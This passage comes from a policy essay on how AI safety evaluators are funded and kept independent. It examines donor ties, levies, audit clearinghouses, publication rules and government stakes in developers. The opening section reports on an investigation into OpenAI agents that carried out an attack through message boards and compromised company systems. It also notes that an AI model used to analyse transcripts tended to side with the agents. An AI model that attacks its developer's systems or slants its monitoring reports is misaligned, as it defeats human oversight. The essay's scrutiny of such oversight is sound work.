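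The agreement excluded other questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says agents had been using such message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

Access improved because the investigators kept reporting what was missing. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first provided about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then 200 more. On a second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit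 and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which let them trace nearly every message in a new sample. A report based only on the first set could have missed most of the attack, even if it was honest.

The investigators did not get everything METR thinks an investigator needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, which it said its own researchers couldn't use either, and the agreed scope excluded training.

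OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether the cuts mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cuts noted in the text. This statement is a valuable protection because readers can't assess the deleted material themselves, but they have to trust the investigators' judgement.

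The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that their judgement was under some pressure. METR depends on good relations with companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts. The companies' control over access influenced the investigators much as the fear of losing a funder would, without any payment. Publishing the drafts would show how large the effect was, but OpenAI would presumably have to agree.

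The investigators did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned relying on AI could weaken the investigation. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze transcripts too long for people to read, but about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. It tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them, although they noticed no lies. A rival's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI might not have agreed to send its confidential records to a competitor. Paying for the same analysis would have cost 4% of CAISSI's annual budget.

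METR also had an interest in protecting further work with OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for them to carry out evaluations inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements fell short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give such evaluators the same access as employees.

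Officials should also be careful about calling this work auditing or oversight. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR says it never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight". A government that cites a METR report as if it were an inspection would be relying on it for more than METR has promised.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR doesn't take money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of the free model access they provide, for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes described METR as open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as they supplied less than half of its funding. That limit was high, so the newer rule is a real improvement.

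METR's donation policy doesn't seem to cover investors, though. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, even though Eric Schmidt has invested in AI. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, that fund's backers include Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Pooled funds are another possible gap. If an Anthropic employee gives to a fund whose managers then choose METR, the gift may not count as one made by an employee or "at the direction of" an employee.

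METR names many of its donors on its website but doesn't say there how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether it depends on one or two of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts sensitive information, including some about funding, into six levels of secrecy. Researchers who didn't know who had given what could hardly favour a large donor, but keeping the amounts from the public has no such benefit.

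Redwood's heavy dependence on one foundation is easier to see. Coefficient Giving awarded it $36,566,000 in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood's yearly revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. At that rate of spending, the new grant would last more than twelve years. If the money is already in the bank, Redwood can publish unwelcome results for years before it needs a renewal.

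The foundation has ties to Anthropic beyond Dustin Moskovitz's early investment. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had influenced grants. It estimates that the foundation has supplied 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research since 2017. That estimate may be unreliable, because the article also puts the foundation's total giving for all causes at $336 million, when the real sum is about $7 billion. But even a much lower share would give one foundation a lot of influence over a small field.

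SaferAI, which rates developers on their safety practices, shows that an evaluator can be critical despite such ties. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and says that an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects including the rating method. Anthropic consistently ranks first in SaferAI's ratings, but SaferAI has repeatedly lowered the company's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. The falling scores are evidence against simple favouritism, and SaferAI publishes its method so that others can check the ranking. However, it has no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest, although one would take little effort to adopt.

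Apollo Research, which has worked with both the British government and developers, has a conflict-of-interest policy. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also argues that evaluators should model themselves on larger, established industries. Some of these are poor models. Accountants have detailed rules on conflicts, but the companies they audit still pay them. A clearinghouse that assigned evaluators to developers could address both who chooses the evaluator and who pays it.

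### Safety money that depends on AI shares

Much more private money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion to give away. If they gave 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, several times what the Gates Foundation spends.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that Anthropic later pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. The fund would hold $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. With earlier pledges from founders and employees, roughly 20% of the company's shares are meant for the public good. VandeHei and Allen ask who gets to decide what counts as the public good.

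TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI companies lost value, money for checking them would shrink just when their problems might be getting worse. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the estimates depend on the value of two potentially volatile companies. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, also doubts the assumed rate of giving, because wealthy Americans have usually given away only 1 or 1.5% a year. At 1%, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion a year.

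That would still pay for a hundred grants the size of Redwood's every year. Evaluation is cheap compared with what these donors might give, so a crash need not end their support unless they cut evaluation first. The dependence is also only partial at present. METR's donors include older foundations such as Pew and Packard, and most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from a Facebook fortune. Cari Tuna, its co-founder, told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025.

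A bigger problem is that a critical finding could make the donors poorer. Suppose that Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, that charities expect to receive a fifth of that, and that an evaluator's report lowers the share price by 1%. The charities would lose $4 billion. If each lost the same percentage, Redwood would lose less than $400,000 from a grant as large as its present one, and that loss would give it little reason to soften the report. A donor whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares would lose far more and might prefer to fund a different evaluator next time. Donors who sold their shares before making grants would have less reason to mind a critical finding.

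In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger defends philanthropy's role by arguing that government won't move as fast and that "you don't necessarily want [companies] regulating themselves". He notes that the public AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and thinks foundations can train people whom regulators may later hire. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had people at OpenAI within weeks of the attack, which supports his point about speed. He also rejects the idea that his organisation is the "Anthropic Foundation".

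Reich accepts that philanthropy can pay for long experiments that governments avoid. But he regards large gifts as an exercise of power that deserves public scrutiny. He wants donors to submit successful experiments to a democratic government, which decides whether to adopt them. Berger replied that this demands too much public justification from people giving away their own money. His argument works better for malaria vaccines, another of his foundation's causes, than for testing AI. An evaluator's findings can affect what a government allows a company to sell, so the public has a stronger claim to know who paid for them and on what terms.

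### Donors who fear AI

Critics usually worry that money will make evaluators too gentle. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, which mostly writes about online censorship, makes the opposite charge. It describes a system in which safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. The group is openly hostile to the people it describes, and the fact that evaluators gain from alarm doesn't show that any finding was wrong. But the incentive exists, because grantees know that a foundation that has spent ten years warning about AI would be embarrassed if the danger turned out to be small.

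Such a donor could bias the evidence without asking anyone to lie. It might fund researchers who already expect the worst, who then keep testing until a model misbehaves, publish that result, and leave out the tests that found nothing. One of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot" in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Someone with that view might read an ambiguous transcript differently from an engineer at OpenAI.

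The published work of METR and Redwood gives some evidence against this. The investigators kept the personal opinion out of their report, and they reported finding no case of an agent successfully rewriting the earlier part of its transcript. They also worried that their AI assistants might be exaggerating how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. METR's *Why donate?* lists a randomised trial which found that experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. An evaluator that wanted every result to make AI look powerful wouldn't highlight that trial to donors.

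Donors also have less control than developers over what the public learns. OpenAI could decide which records the investigators saw and which passages they published, and nothing in the report suggests that Coefficient Giving had that power. OpenAI also had the records to expose any exaggeration and a good reason to do so, whereas almost nobody outside the company could have known if the investigators had been too lenient. A false alarm is therefore more likely to be exposed than false reassurance, at least when the evidence comes from a developer's own files. This protection against exaggeration is weaker for claims about future models, which no records can settle.

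A donor's fears seem more likely to affect the choice of subject. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says its grant would pay for developing tests of AI agents that act on their own and for helping governments and companies run them. The EU AI Office now pays METR for advice on the same kind of danger, so a priority that donors supported has become part of a public body's work. It may well be the right priority, and the Hugging Face attack makes it look better than it did in 2024. But an official who wanted equally detailed tests for discrimination in hiring would need a different supplier, and might find that no donor had funded one.

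## Levies, firewalls and other safeguards

Officials could use a compulsory levy to make AI developers pay for tests that officials need but no donor wants to fund. The money would come from the same companies that might otherwise donate it, but they couldn't stop paying after a harsh report. A company could still choose its evaluator, suggest the questions, cut the report or hire the people who wrote it. Preventing this requires other firewalls, which are rules or structures that keep funders out of decisions about what evaluators test, find and publish.

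| What a funder could influence | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| How much money the evaluator gets | A levy, or a cap on any donor's share | A new law, or large gifts refused |
| Who does the evaluation | Assignment by a neutral body | Another body to staff and pay for |
| Which questions it covers | A ban on earmarked gifts, and recusal | Fewer gifts, and fewer experts in the room |
| What the public learns | A fixed publication date and a donor register | Less cooperation from developers and private donors |
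| Where the staff work next | A cooling-off period | Harder recruitment |

### Drug-review fees and their deadlines

Since 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing their drugs and spend the fees on more reviewers. Taxes had paid for the work until then, and companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained that approvals took too long. In the 2026 financial year a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data, and about $440,000 a year for an approved product. Industry fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs and nearly half of its whole budget.

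No single drug company can gain influence by threatening to withhold its FDA review fees, because it pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and it can't sell the drug without a review. Congress also tried to keep the fees from replacing public money. The FDA can collect them only if public spending on drug review stays above a set minimum. The bill for a NIST foundation has no such protection.

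Companies regain some influence when they act together. The fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal FDA officials negotiate with the industry's trade associations over what companies will pay and what the agency will promise in return. The FDA consults patient and consumer groups separately, publishes minutes of the industry meetings and sends the resulting agreement to Congress. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers, so lawmakers have a strong reason not to change the agreement.

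The industry mainly wanted speed. The FDA promised to finish 90% of its reviews by fixed deadlines, now ten months for a standard new drug and six for a priority one. For the first ten years, the law also barred the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after they went on sale. The companies thus paid for the part of the FDA's job that they wanted done faster, which resembles donor agenda-setting, except that Congress agreed to it.

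Congress's audit office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons changed little, from 3.10% in the eight years before the fees to 3.47% in the eight years after.

Daniel Carpenter, who later helped to write the strict test for capture, studied the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they reported that approvals bunched up in the two months before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a severe new warning on the label were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to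 the journal, and the researchers corrected some of it. In a 2012 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Reviewers may have rushed their last unresolved cases, but difficult applications may also take longest, and comparisons of this kind can't fully separate these explanations. The extra safety problems also don't show that the fees did more harm than good. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

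If deadlines did cause the problems, the source of the money mattered less than the promise to meet them, since reviewers paid from taxes would have rushed too. An AI levy could lead to the same problems. The White House already asks developers for their models only 30 days before release, and when the levy came up for renewal, developers might offer more money in return for a promise to finish testing in 20. Congress could avoid this by making the levy permanent and keeping test times out of any talks about fees.

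### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for enforcing its Digital Services Act against them. Each year the European Commission estimates the cost of supervision and divides it among the services in proportion to their users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. The first round, for 2023, was to raise about €45 million.

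The cap shifts costs between companies. Suppose supervision costs €40 million and three platforms have 200 million, 100 million and 100 million users. They would owe €20 million, €10 million and €10 million. If the third made no profit, its cap would be zero and the other two would cover its share, paying about €26.7 million and €13.3 million. Meta, which faced a bill of about €11 million, complained that loss-making companies paid nothing however much supervision they needed.

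This formula would work badly for AI. OpenAI lost money throughout 2025, so a cap based on profit would have exempted one of the companies that most needed testing. With a cap of 0.05% of revenue, OpenAI could have owed up to roughly $6.5 million on sales of about $13 billion.

Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set their 2023 fees. The court accepted that the Commission could charge the companies, but ruled that its method for counting users was so essential to the fee that it belonged in a delegated act, a more formal kind of EU rule, and not in the individual fee decisions. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year while the Commission fixed the error, so the companies got no immediate refund. Anyone drafting an AI levy divided by users, computing power or the number of models needs to include a legally sound way to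 count them, or the payers will contest it.

### New York's charge on AI developers

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no similar fee for supervising general-purpose models. From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, according to the statute's text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The charge applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not develop or operate such a model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid.

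The money supports a small new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. The office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). By mid-November it had opened registration for developers, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

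The section that creates the charge contains no renewal date and no promise of speed in return, so developers have less to bargain over than drug companies do. But it doesn't explain how to calculate each developer's share. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and has two payers, one with revenue of $30 billion and the other with $600 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $3 million, which is 0.01% of the larger company's revenue and 0.5% of the smaller's. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the smaller company would pay about $118,000. The department will have to choose a formula, and each company will presumably argue for the one that lowers its share.

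The levy also may not pay for any evaluations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes an office that receives incident reports and developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk, and can write further reporting rules. Its staff might learn to spot a weak assessment, but the law doesn't require them to test models. A developer that refused to pay would face a penalty equal to the amount it owed. Failing to file would cost another $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of this size. However, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

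Proposals in Washington have mostly relied on tax revenue. According to Roll Call, the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the federal centre, then called CAISI, plus any fees from licensing private verifiers. Congress would still have to approve the money each year, and the centre's powers would end three years after the law took effect. The verifiers would pay the fees, but would presumably pass the cost on to the developers they assess. A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set up a similar licensing system. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, mentions no levy on developers.

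A federal levy wouldn't need to be large. If five developers shared the $100 million equally, each would owe $20 million a year, a tiny part of what OpenAI spends on research.

### Capping a donor's share

An evaluator without a levy can limit its dependence by capping the share of its budget that comes from any one donor. Under a 20% cap, it needs at least five donors, and losing one would hurt but not close it. An established body with many supporters can meet the cap easily, but a new one may have to turn down much of the money it is offered. If a new evaluator had $2 million from small donors and a foundation offered it $18 million, a 25% cap would let it accept only about $670,000, leaving it with a budget of about $2.67 million instead of $20 million.

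Caps also fail if several donors have the same source of wealth. Five foundations built on Anthropic shares would satisfy a 20% cap and might all lose money because of the same report. The cap would have to treat related donors as one, which is easy for a company and its subsidiaries but harder for friends who invested together.

A ban on company money is more common in AI policy research. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has never accepted donations from for-profit organisations, according to GovAI's *Governance*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also refuses them, according to IAPS's *Governance*. Both also turn down any money that they believe might compromise their independence. That second rule depends on the judgement of the people applying it, who may be least likely to suspect donors they agree with.

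A ban on company funding doesn't prevent dependence on a foundation. GovAI says most of its funding so far has come from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Even a generous cap of 50% from any one funder would have forced it to refuse some of that money or grow more slowly. Neither organisation's main work is testing models, so their policies show how researchers limit conflicts of interest, but not how an evaluator could pay for expensive tests without a developer's help.

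### Who chooses the evaluator

In early December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to hire its own auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

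*Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, quotes a warning by the Center for Democracy and Technology that companies may be reluctant to retain rigorous auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, from Tech Policy Press, points out that the small size of many assessors adds to the risk.

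Developers disagree about the remedy. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI's blueprint would let each developer hire its own auditor, while Anthropic's framework calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Fathom campaigns for licensed private verifiers, so it has a reason to prefer Anthropic's version, but its distinction is sound. Anthropic still leaves developers some choice. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that developers should engage at least one qualified evaluator, and that governments and industry should make sure evaluators have enough money and access.

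The Federation of American Scientists went further in September 2026 and proposed a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. It would work roughly like this:

1. A developer that opts in pays a fee to the clearinghouse instead of hiring an auditor.
2. The clearinghouse accredits audit firms that meet minimum standards, under direct government oversight.
3. It assigns an accredited firm to each audit and checks for conflicts of interest.
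4. The fees finance the audits and help new firms enter the market.

The federation wants private firms to do the audits partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. It compares its scheme with car crash tests and with financial auditing, where a board under government oversight accredits the auditors. The second comparison is only partly encouraging, since companies choose and pay their financial auditors, a choice the clearinghouse would take away.

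The proposal's weak point is that membership is opt-in. Suppose five developers pay $10 million each and the clearinghouse spends all of it on ten audit firms. One developer gets a harsh report and leaves. If the clearinghouse spread the loss evenly, the firm that wrote the report would lose $1 million, whereas a firm working directly for that developer might have lost the whole $10 million. The auditor has much less to fear, but the clearinghouse has lost a fifth of its income, and its managers may start to question the firm's accreditation. Compulsory membership, which FINRA has for stockbrokers, would prevent this. So would a rule that the government buys only from participating developers, at least for companies that want government contracts.

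Neutral assignment also needs rules on access, because a developer could still help a lenient auditor more than a strict one. Membership terms could require developers to give every assigned auditor the same access, and the clearinghouse could publish how long each developer took to provide it. The clearinghouse would need staff with enough technical knowledge to judge whether a delay was justified, and such staff are expensive.

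Accreditation creates a different problem, because whoever controls it can exclude evaluators for political reasons. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some third-party evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has produced many of the field's donors. VandeHei and Allen say that the Trump administration deeply distrusts the movement. Some suspicion of donors' influence is reasonable, but an official who disliked a group's findings could use its donors as a pretext to refuse it a licence. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder.

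Unlike the clearinghouse, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory. According to PolicyRisk's summary, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to use a licensed verifier at least every six months. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and could lose their licence if that changed. The summary doesn't mention neutral assignment, so developers would presumably still choose their own verifiers. The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over harm from models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That might persuade small firms and their insurers to enter the market, but it would also give verifiers less reason to be careful.

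### Who chooses the questions

A funder that can't pick the evaluator might still earmark its money for a particular project. The usual safeguard is to ban earmarking, so that gifts go into a general budget that the evaluator controls. Some donors will then give less, or nothing, because they care about only one risk. The ban also can't stop staff from guessing what a large donor would like. An evaluator could reduce the guessing by having outsiders write its list of priorities before it asks for money, and by publishing its reasons when it departs from the list.

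A levy can be earmarked too. New York's charge pays only for the duties in the RAISE Act, which concern incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An office funded this way can't easily spend the money on testing for smaller harms, such as chatbots defrauding individuals. Legislators may have good reasons to start with disasters, but the law would then limit public testing just as a donor's grant agreement might.

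The safety threshold a model must meet matters as much as what the audit tests. Fathom notes that both Anthropic's framework and the House draft would have the federal centre set the safety outcomes a model must meet, while OpenAI would have it set only the audit method. Under OpenAI's plan, an auditor might measure perfectly how much a model helps with a bioweapon but have no public standard for how much is too much. A company could then follow the required method and set that limit itself.

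Recusal keeps people with a conflict of interest out of a decision. GovAI has two levels of recusal. Staff with a moderate conflict step back from the decision, and those with a strong one must also avoid giving opinions or other input that could bias it. The second level is useful because a respected colleague can settle a matter in conversation before anyone votes. The NIST foundation bill's recusal rule covers only financial interests.

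In a small field, recusal can remove most of the people who understand the subject. On a panel of six experts on biological risks, for example, two might have worked for the developer being evaluated and two might be paid by a foundation that campaigned about its models. Strict recusal would leave two people to decide. The panel could instead have the other four answer technical questions in writing and publish their answers, which would let it use their knowledge without giving them private influence over the decision.

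### What the public gets to read

Oostrom's findings on selective publication in drug trials give some reason to think that rules on publication would do the most good. Like drug researchers, an AI evaluator could register its tests in advance, recording which risks it planned to cover, how many attempts it would make and when it would publish. If the record would help a developer prepare for the tests, the evaluator could file it under seal and open it afterwards. Readers could then compare the record with the published results to see what had been left out.

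Under guaranteed publication, a report would come out on a fixed date unless a named official gave a written national security reason for withholding it. The developer could correct errors and ask for the removal of dangerous details or trade secrets, but the evaluator would make the final decision. The rule can't be absolute because publishing some findings would help attackers. Because developers can withdraw voluntary access, the guarantee works best where the law requires them to give access or where they have all accepted the same terms in advance.

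Recent laws and bills are weaker than this. Under the FRONTIER Act, as PolicyRisk describes it, a developer would have 14 days to respond to a verifier's assessment, and the verifier would have another seven to give its opinion on the response. The Commerce Department would receive the final report, but the public couldn't obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. Large developers would also undergo annual audits and have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The company would apparently make the redactions itself. The bill could require the auditor to state whether they hid anything important, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack were able to do.

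From January 2028, New York's office must report on safety incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. Anonymity would protect companies that report honestly, which may encourage more of them to do so. It would also prevent readers from learning which developer had the most incidents, or whether the office was more lenient with one payer than another. Because so few companies are registered, outsiders might still guess the names, sometimes incorrectly.

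Readers need to know who paid as well as what the evaluator found. A useful donor register would give each donor's name, the amount and date of the donation, any conditions, and its share of the evaluator's budget. GovAI names its main institutional funders on its governance page but gives no amounts, and IAPS's page gives only the kinds of donor it accepts. A full register costs almost nothing to run, though some donors will refuse to appear in it. It can mislead if it lists only the last organisation to handle the money, so an evaluator with a grant from a pooled fund should also list the fund's main contributors.

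### Where evaluators work next

A cooling-off period stops someone from moving straight from an evaluator to a company they have tested. Like most safeguards on staff, it costs more than it seems to. If UK AISI paid departing researchers for six months' leave at its top advertised salary of £145,000, each departure would cost £72,500. Fifteen a year would cost about £1.1 million, or nearly 2% of the institute's core budget. If the leave were unpaid, staff would lose that income, and many good candidates would never apply. A long cooling-off period would also make Kratsios's plan to bring in industry experts for short tours of duty almost impossible.

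American accounting law puts much of the burden on the employer. Since 2002 it has barred an audit firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. An AI version might require a developer that hires the leader of its own evaluation to use a different evaluator next time. The employee would still be free to take the job. But the rule would work only where several evaluators exist, and a developer could disqualify a strict evaluator by hiring its team leader.

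A more modest rule would require staff to report job talks with a developer and stop working on its models from that day. It would miss people who only hope for an offer. A second evaluator could check a sample of the judgements made by anyone who leaves for a developer within a year. This would be manageable because it would apply to only a few people, and staff who expected such a check would have more reason to be careful.

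### When the government owns part of a developer

All these safeguards depend on the government being a neutral payer or referee. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested giving the US government 5% of the company, which would end that neutrality. A sovereign wealth fund would hold the stake and could pay investment returns directly to Americans, as Alaska does with its oil money. VandeHei and Allen report that the plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. There is a precedent for federal shareholding, since the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

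If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the government's 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. A report that lowered the share price by 1% would then cost the government $500 million on paper, or fifty times CAISI's annual budget. A cap on donations wouldn't cover the stake, and a levy wouldn't help either, because the conflict would come from the evaluator's employer owning part of the company being tested, however the evaluator was funded.

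However, the government already gains from OpenAI's success. Federal corporate tax takes 21% of a profitable company's taxable income, a bigger claim on its profits than a 5% stake would be. Officials also care about jobs, the stock market and competition with China. But tax applies to every developer. If an unfavourable report sent OpenAI's customers to Google, the Treasury would collect much of the lost tax from Google instead, while the government's stake in OpenAI would still lose value. The stake would therefore add a reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals. Buying equal shares in all the developers would weaken that reason, but the government would then lose more money when a finding embarrassed the whole industry.

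Ordinary voters would have little at stake. Divided among some 340 million Americans, $50 billion is about $147 each, so a 1% fall would cost each person $1.47. The officials who had arranged the deal and promised payments to the public would probably mind a fall much more.

Pollution law offers some evidence on how governments regulate what they own. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared public and private bodies covered by US clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized, which suggests that public ownership doesn't by itself make a regulator stricter. The result may not carry over to a small government stake in a technology company, because the public bodies were mostly utilities and hospitals wholly owned by a government, often a local one with no profits to protect.

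A fund could hold the shares without voting rights, under managers who have no contact with the evaluator. This separation would also keep inside information from the fund, since the results of a pre-release test could move the share price. Congress could also place the evaluator outside the department that held the shares, and fix its publication dates by law so that nobody could delay a report until after a sale. These safeguards would not stop a president who controlled both bodies from caring about the share price.

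New York's disclosure rule would at least record the stake Altman suggested if the developer is privately held. Such a developer must tell the state's office about anyone who owns 5% or more of it, a threshold the stake would just meet. The threshold for a listed company is 50%, so the same stake would go unreported.

The simplest safeguard would be for the government not to own shares in companies it tests. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, chiefly to avoid overheating the Norwegian economy, but this rule also keeps it from owning domestic companies that Norwegian regulators supervise. The United States couldn't copy the rule and still give its citizens a share of OpenAI. It could instead tax AI profits across the industry and distribute the proceeds. The government would then have an interest in the industry's success but no financial reason to favour one company over another.

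## Whether compromised capacity is better than none

Refusing outside money doesn't by itself make an evaluator independent. The government funds CAISSI, which in 2026 lost its leaders, stopped publishing some of its work and came under closer White House control.

### CAISSI's troubles in 2026

The White House reportedly forced out Collin Burns as director in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July. The Commerce Department then told Axios that it expected to name a new director within weeks. By 8 November it had not named one, and the head of NIST was still filling in, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

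The centre's reports stopped between the two departures. On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was to continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

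That order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The centre's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The order therefore gave an important part of the testing to agencies that publish much less than the centre does.

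The halt was only partial. NIST lists several publications by the centre since June, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot. The centre assessed Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. It has also published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. But NIST lists no assessment of an American model since the halt, and the last one before the halt seems to date from the Biden administration.

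This may be innocent, since anyone can test an open-weight Chinese model and publish the results, while the centre's agreements with American developers may limit what it can say about their models. But the Chinese results were also politically useful. When the centre evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. If a government publishes only its rivals' faults, the public gets a misleading picture even when every report is accurate. There is no sign that staff distorted individual results. In their GLM-5.2 assessment, which NIST released on 17 July, they said the model might resist hijacking and attempts to defeat its safeguards better than the other Chinese open-weight models they had tested.

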